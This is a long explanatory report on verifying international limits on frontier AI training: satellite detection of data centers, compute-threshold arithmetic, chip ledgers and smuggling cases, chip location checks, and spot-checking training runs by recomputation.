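Part of the argument was over what the proposed group would discuss. A United Nations transcript shows that the meeting accepted a Dutch diplomat's compromise, which followed the wording of the treaty's ban. The group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. VEREX had left the same questions about agents and quantities open in 1993.

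Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, though Russia says it wants stronger verification than most states do. The news agency Interfax (2026) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September 2026 for a universal, legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" at the August session.

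That question was awkward for the United States because President Trump had seemed to reverse a quarter-century of American policy a year earlier. On 23 September 2025, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opportunity. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary published on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, is much more sceptical, noting that the White House published no plan and that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December session.

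American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he discussed verification at the end of his speech. The officials also sidestepped a question about how anyone would establish that such a system worked.

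Some of these uses are plausible. Software that compares trade records with declared activity might have flagged Iraq's imports of growth medium sooner. It could do little to detect a laboratory that publishes nothing, buys ordinary supplies and omits its real work from its declarations. It also cannot give inspectors the right to enter a building.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if members do not agree. Even if they agree, they will only have recommended a group to discuss verification, and inspections would require a further agreement.

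## Can large training runs be detected from outside?

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, with buildings, electricity and cooling to support them, whereas a biological weapons programme may fit in one laboratory. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that this physical bulk makes computing easier to monitor than data or algorithms. States could look for the facilities with national technical means, as they did for missile bases. How much they would learn depends on the detection floor, which is the smallest facility that outside observation reliably finds, and on how much training a developer could do in a smaller one.

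### What satellites can see

Large data centers take long enough to build that observers have many chances to notice them. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, and then add a roof and machinery. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, runs a public survey of these sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Free satellite images with 10-metre pixels can show cleared land and new buildings.

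A finished data hall is a large, flat-roofed building much like a warehouse, but with distinctive machinery around it. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers usually stand on the roof or beside the walls. Epoch AI also looks for lines of diesel backup generators and for a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. To recognise these features, analysts need images with pixels of 50 cm or less, which companies sell. The features vary between countries and designs. In hot places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

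Analysts can use images to check a builder's claims. In April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and that what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised that the data center would be operating by September 2025, and builders were still working on the roof in November.

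Observers can also count equipment and compare it with a legal limit. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Local residents complained, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This resembles a small arms control inspection, but the site's location was already known, and a hostile government would not have let an aircraft fly over it.

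Ordinary images show construction better than activity, because a data center looks much the same whether its chips are busy or idle. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. In December 2025, the thermal imaging company SatVu (2025) released an image, with pixels 3.5 metres wide, of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu told Lagonsin (2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*) that heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the site were running. Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that little change in temperature over the day may be another clue, because a working data center's chips never stop.

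### Estimating size from cooling equipment

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and then finds it in satellite images. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then converts these observations into power:

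power for computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch divides the result by the power that one chip and its share of the servers would need.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a site permit converts to about 212 megawatts. In less exact comparisons with other estimates, the model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch adjusted the model to fit those same reference values, so it may do worse at new sites. According to Epoch's own further analysis, 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

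An error of that size hardly matters in a search for a secret site 30 times larger than an agreement allows, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a 100-megawatt site had grown to 120. The model's estimates are also badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

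Estimating computing capacity from power use adds more uncertainty, because chips differ in efficiency. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with 824 at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Yet Epoch estimates that Abilene has more computing capacity, equivalent to about 1,019,000 H100 chips, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. When companies do not reveal which chips they have installed, Epoch infers this from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time.

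Epoch AI's survey covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. By 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The survey lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts and about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

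Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly American and mostly opened since 2024, so many of the missing chips are in places it has not tried to document. The 45% is therefore not the chance that an observer would find a given data center. But the survey does not show how well the method would work against a secretive government, since most of the companies in it file permits and talk to journalists.

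### Why power does not reveal purpose

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day, while a data center draws power almost continuously. Someone with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have this pattern. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The largest reach 500 megawatts. The data center in SatVu's thermal image was one of these mines, and its heat proved that the machines were running but not that they were being used for AI. Scher and Thiergart also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

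Observers who know that a site holds AI chips still can't tell whether it is training a model, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Epoch notes that training draws power fairly predictably while inference and research fluctuate far more, so someone with detailed electricity records might get a hint of which is under way. But the utility would have to supply those records, and nobody has shown that the difference is reliable enough to support an accusation. Intercepting the site's communications would not help much either, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest and irregular traffic to cross the site's boundary.

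Even learning who is using a site can be hard, because companies often rent computing capacity from one another under secret contracts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, gives the site's address, names its owner and estimates its power in detail, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

### How small a site can observers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, examined how these clues change as a data center shrinks. They compared sites with the capacity of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s, which draw roughly 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts.

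The equipment for 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual for a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the kind of air-cooled chillers that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt data center needs only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

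The number of places to check also rises as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures exclude other buildings that look similar or use electricity similarly.

Researchers have concluded that observers can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their main experimental evidence is a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. In a sample of sites, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

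The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the point at which the program starts to fail could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also very few. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

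Besides the success rate on known data centers, a verifier needs to know how often a program would raise false alarms when searching a whole country. If it examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other evidence. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the site. Baker and colleagues similarly expect images to work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They add that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could also point to an unknown data center.

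The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching from scratch. It thinks that even data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are, and that automated detection is still mostly an idea. Epoch's analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers they hadn't known about while looking for a Meta site in Ohio, but they say they miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

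These judgments are easier to reconcile if recognising a data center and finding one are treated as separate tasks. Software can apparently recognise a 10-megawatt site from a picture of the right building. Finding that building in a large country, without a news report or a permit to narrow the search, is harder, and nobody has publicly tested it. Ten megawatts is best read as a plausible minimum detectable size for a government that searches systematically and follows up its leads, and an optimistic one for researchers using only public information.

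### How much training fits below the floor?

A limit on training is usually a number of operations, so a comparison with the detection floor requires a conversion from FLOP to megawatts. At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 90 days it completes

4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they draw about 32 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs about 320 chips and 0.3 megawatts.

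Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in four published proposals for international rules. Two of the proposals, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, would ban only training runs larger than 10^27 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit at 10^25, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets it at 10^24. Some proposals also require a licence or monitoring at a lower level. The table applies the same arithmetic to each threshold, with 10^26 added for comparison.

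| Threshold (FLOP) | Ban above it | Licence or monitoring above it | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Time needed with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | – | 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |
| 10^26 | – | – | 32,000 | 32 MW | 9.5 months |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 3,200 | 3 MW | 4 weeks |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | – | 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
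| 10^22 | – | Scher and colleagues | 3 | 3 kW | 42 minutes |

The last column matters because a rule on total FLOP does not limit how long a run may take. A site with 10,000 H100s, at the detection floor, performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Observers who were confident of finding every larger site could therefore be fairly confident that no single hidden site had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. But a hidden site could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, and 10^25 or less within a month. For the stricter proposals, satellites could only supplement another method, such as tracking chips. Scher and colleagues' proposal would need such a method in any case, because it would also monitor any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

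Aguirre also proposes a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, and Miotti and colleagues propose one of 10^19. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so these limits correspond to about 100,000 and 10,000 chips. If such a limit applied to whole sites, it would be easier to check from outside than a limit on total FLOP. The size of a site's cooling plant indicates how fast the site could compute, but the total also depends on how long the chips have been used on one model.

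Sites well above the floor are easy to find but hard to clear of suspicion. By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, several times the highest limit in the table. That figure is an upper bound on the compute used for training there. An observer who knows a site's power can rule out a violation only if the site is too small for a prohibited training run. The owner of a larger site might have spent the whole period serving customers or training one enormous model, and knowing the site's power would not let the observer tell which.

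These conversions will also go out of date. Epoch believes that most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 work about twice as fast as the peak used here. If developers achieve 30% of that speed, each chip does about 1.5 times as much work as in the table. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, and expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would then fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to about 0.44. With both changes, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 9.5 megawatts, slightly less than the detection floor. The compute threshold may also have to fall as algorithms improve.

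Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of an AI agreement to fail as thresholds come down. Monitoring the chips at a declared site remains nearly as effective at a lower threshold because each chip is already under watch, but an observer looking for unknown sites has to search for smaller buildings among more innocent ones.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

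All of these estimates assume that nobody is hiding the data center, but a government that broke an agreement would have a strong reason to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could not be fully confident that such a government had no hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding a site of 100,000 would be difficult, but they stress that researchers have studied the question too little to say much more.

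Intelligence agencies supplied most of the leads to secret nuclear facilities, and verifiers would probably depend on them to find secret training runs too. A large data center needs builders, engineers, equipment and a lot of electricity, any of which could reveal it. A site with a few hundred chips involves fewer people and purchases, so human sources become less useful at about the same site size as satellites do.

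### Training spread over several sites

A training run can be spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data. The sites then exchange the adjustments they have calculated, combine them and update every copy.

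Large companies already split training across multiple buildings or sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has also trained models across more than one campus.

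Epoch modelled how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The sites would exchange results about every five seconds, and each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. The run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single sites when they can get enough electricity.

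Even the smallest of those 23 sites would have 300 megawatts, 30 times the detection floor, so spreading the run would not hide it. But an observer who found all 23 sites could not tell from their cooling equipment whether they were training one model or 23, which would make it harder to measure the run and therefore to enforce a limit on its size.

Training over the ordinary internet could weaken detection more, because the participating computers may be small and widely scattered. Such training is far behind the frontier, mainly because communication is slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train if home connections had to carry every update in full. The DiLoCo technique allows each participant to take up to 500 training steps between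 exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows as more participants join. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

By the end of 2025, the largest models trained from the start in this way had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who do not have to trust one another. Google researchers have published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), but large developers have reasons unrelated to secrecy for studying these methods, such as coping with equipment failures and reusing older chips.

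Epoch found that the compute used in training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, whose network at its peak could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

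Internet training therefore poses little threat to a ban above 10^27 FLOP at present, but it could already exceed the lower thresholds. The largest active network that Epoch found in late 2025, Templar, achieved about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, equivalent to 2,250 H100s in the calculation above. At that rate it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and 10^25 in just over four months. Templar's organisers publicise their work, so it can be detected without satellites. But Epoch concludes that such projects limit which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centers.

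## Can AI chips be accounted for as nuclear material is?

Verifiers would not have to search as much for hidden data centers if they tracked the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Nuclear material accountancy is based on the same idea.

### Chips compared with fissile material

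| Feature | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Many mines, reactors and plants | A handful of companies at the key steps |
| Measurement | By weight and radiation, with some error | By counting |
| Identity | None for powders and liquids | A serial number and often a secret digital key |
| Traces | Radiation and particles that are hard to clean away | None once someone removes the chip |
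| Civilian use | Power stations and research | Millions of chips in ordinary businesses |
| Work needed after diversion | Days to months | Almost none |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years at the frontier, longer for other work |

The supply of chips is easier to watch than that of uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Keeping a ledger of chips would still require access in several countries, including China, which has its own chipmakers.

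Chips are also easier to account for, because a count has no measurement error. If a data center should have 50,000 chips and has 49,990, ten are missing. Serial numbers make it harder to borrow chips from another site for an inspection, because the borrowed chips would have the wrong numbers.

Chips emit no radiation, which is a serious disadvantage for inspectors. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find after the material is gone, but chips leave no such trace in a room once they are removed. A stolen chip is also ready for use as soon as someone installs it in a working server.

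Gaming cards make it harder to decide which chips to count. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips. They expect an agreement to exempt gaming cards, partly because recalling those already sold would be impractical. They think that a buyer who tried to collect a huge number would attract attention, but that the cards would remain a source of small amounts of computing power.

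### A ledger from factory to scrapyard

Baker describes how a chip ledger could work, though he presents it as a test of feasibility, not a policy proposal. Each state would report the identifier, specifications and location of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation, and also list the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, storage sites, data centers and scrapping facilities, or briefly in transit between them. A large batch found anywhere else would be evidence of a violation.

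Instruments on the factory's machines would record how many chips were made. Inspectors would compare that number with the materials the factory bought, and monitors at the gate would check what left, as American monitors once did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Cameras would cover the chips in transit, and the vehicles would carry GPS devices.

At a data center, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the ledger and ask the operator to produce those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and search the other rooms to find any that the ledger did not list. An operator might claim to have just shipped the requested chips elsewhere, so Baker suggests a minimum time between receiving chips and sending them on. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips, because an owner could otherwise report them as melted and keep them.

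Baker counts at least five overlapping ways to catch anyone trying to use many chips at a secret site, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. Baker bases this judgment on the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control, because nobody has run a chip ledger of this kind.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If they sample at random, the number of checks they need is roughly

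checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Suppose a ledger lists 20 million chips and 10,000 are missing. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check about 4,600, or 0.023% of the total. This share is small because a violation on that scale involves thousands of chips. If only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need 46,000 checks, and if 100 were missing, they would need 460,000. Lower compute thresholds therefore require more checks, even when the ledger lists every chip.

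The number of checks also depends on how quickly a cheater could benefit. Since 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four weeks, inspectors enforcing a limit of that size might want a new sample every month, or about 55,000 checks a year. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. He also estimates that chip inspections would interrupt production worth at most 0.006% of the world economy, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He calls these calculations very rough, but they suggest that the cost of inspectors would not be the main obstacle.

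Sampling tests whether the ledger is correct but not whether it is complete, so a great deal depends on the opening inventory.

### An open-source balance

The nearest thing to a public inventory is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity each major company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to draw up this balance:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
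| World total | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Not traced | 4.5 |
| – attributed to China | 1.12 |
| – other owners, including smaller known companies | 3.36 |
| Likely to stay unaccounted for after more research | about 1 |

They describe these as chips, but the unit appears to be H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI said an error of 1 million H100-equivalents was about 5% of its total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

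A million H100s could fill 100 facilities of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Working together for 90 days, they could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any of the proposed training limits allows. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because the dataset tracks who owns chips, not where they are, so a company whose purchases are well known could still keep some of its chips at a secret site. The largest hidden cluster may also be smaller than a million chips, since many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to small, unconnected buyers.

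The gap also looks larger in the public tally than it would in a cooperating state's own records. Epoch's researchers cannot see most invoices, so they estimate sales from chip companies' revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures. They assign chips to the large buyers and put the rest in a category called "Other", for which they have no comprehensive breakdown. The error in April arose because they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". It was about as large as the amount Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained.

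A government could require every chip seller and owner to report serial numbers, then match the lists against each other. Most chips with no publicly known owner would presumably appear on one of the lists. No government has published such an inventory, so we don't know how many chips would still be unaccounted for. If a state falsified its own records, verifiers would have to rely on those of foreign suppliers, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium.

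Gaps in the opening inventory should matter less over time. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power grew at the same rate, chips made before an agreement would provide 40% of it after one year and about 6% after three.

Old chips would fall behind newer ones but keep working. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced only about 0.45% of them a year. A million hidden H100s could therefore still be enough to exceed a fixed compute limit years later, even after they had become a negligible share of the world's stock of AI chips.

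### How chips have gone missing

American export controls provide the best evidence on how chips drop out of commercial records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. In the smuggling cases it describes, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

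Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

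Nobody has measured what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch reused parts of CNAS's work, so the two estimates are not independent.

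Some trade and inventory records show discrepancies like those that nuclear inspectors investigate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of about 50,000.

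Neither discrepancy proves smuggling, because customs offices may classify the same goods differently. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules. American authorities have opened a criminal investigation of the company, but their statement announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Paper records are easy to falsify. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of equipment to China. The indictment alleges that documents named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official that all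 27 had gone to China.

Serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In a case involving the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that smugglers used a hair dryer to peel serial number stickers off real servers, then put the stickers on dummies to show inspectors. Checking electricity supplies might have raised suspicion earlier. Officials cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* say the Bangkok company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space needed to run them. Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign, saying a startup may buy servers before finding space for them.

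These cases show which records need checking, but they are not a fair test of an agreement, because the smugglers were evading a rule that China does not share, and reselling the chips is legal there. If China joined an agreement with a ledger, its government would have to declare smuggled chips too, and verifiers would have to establish whether it had left any out.

### Checking where a chip is

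Avellar and Grunewald assessed methods that American export officials could introduce within about a year. The maturity and effectiveness ratings below are their own judgments.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High cost, dummy equipment |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
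| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's response to a signal | Novel | High | Cannot follow a chip in transit |

In a random return, an official would name a chip and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a place such as a nearby embassy. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so this would add little disruption. Sampling 0.023% of chips would remove about one for every 20 that fail in a year.

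The timing method uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using its secret digital key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 km of cable away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the signal may have taken an indirect route. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

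Evaders could delay replies to obscure a chip's location, use fast private cables to make it seem closer to a server than it is, or take control of the servers that time the replies. More servers near likely smuggling routes would make this harder. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot reply, so inspectors would have to follow up on chips that went too long without replying.

Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of location checks for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The technology's readiness for wide use is disputed. In March 2026, an American industry association called location requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports a bill that would require location checks, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia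 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This could be the first large test, but Nvidia would run it, and a treaty partner such as China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word. On 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering the bill (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

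### What a balanced ledger would prove

Accounting should track the location of new data center chips at least as well as it tracks plutonium, because inspectors can count the chips and record them from the factory onward. It works less well for chips sold before an agreement, for gaming cards, and for catching violations that need only a few hundred chips.

The comparison is weakest in what inspectors can conclude from a correct account. If 8 kg of plutonium is still in its sealed container, nobody has made it into a bomb, but a chip with the right serial number can be in the right rack and still be training a prohibited model. The user may even be in another country, since Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. To get the same assurance as they do from sealed plutonium, inspectors would have to switch the chip off and verify that it stayed off, which Koopmanschap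 and Barten suggest for cases where monitoring leaves too much doubt. For chips that remain in use, inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are computing.

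## Can inspectors with access tell what a data center is computing?

Permitted and prohibited AI training can run on the same chips. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminals differ at most in their code and data.

A developer could show which kind of training it is doing by handing over its code, data and weights. But these are its most valuable secrets, and a rival that obtained the weights could use the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a developer's account of its training without seeing most of this material.

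### Recomputing parts of a training run

Many later proposals build on Shavit's four-step scheme, which relies on training being almost repeatable. Anyone who starts from the same weights and uses the same data in the same order, with the same settings, will get nearly the same model.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory. The software then stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash alone.
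2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the whole model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript, so that it cannot quietly alter the transcript later.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must show which declared run produced each one.
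4. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If they arrive close to the second checkpoint, that segment passes. They can then check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up its compute or testing the finished model.

As with a chip ledger, inspectors can rely on random samples. If a share f of the segments is false and they check k segments at random, then

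chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer declares 1,000 training segments, 100 of them falsified, and inspectors rerun 30 chosen at random. Each choice has a 90% chance of landing on a true segment, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Inspectors would therefore expose the false declaration about 96% of the time by repeating only 3% of the training.

Even 3% of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 2,900 H100s for a month at 40% of their peak speed. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter segments would cut this to about 290 H100s, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

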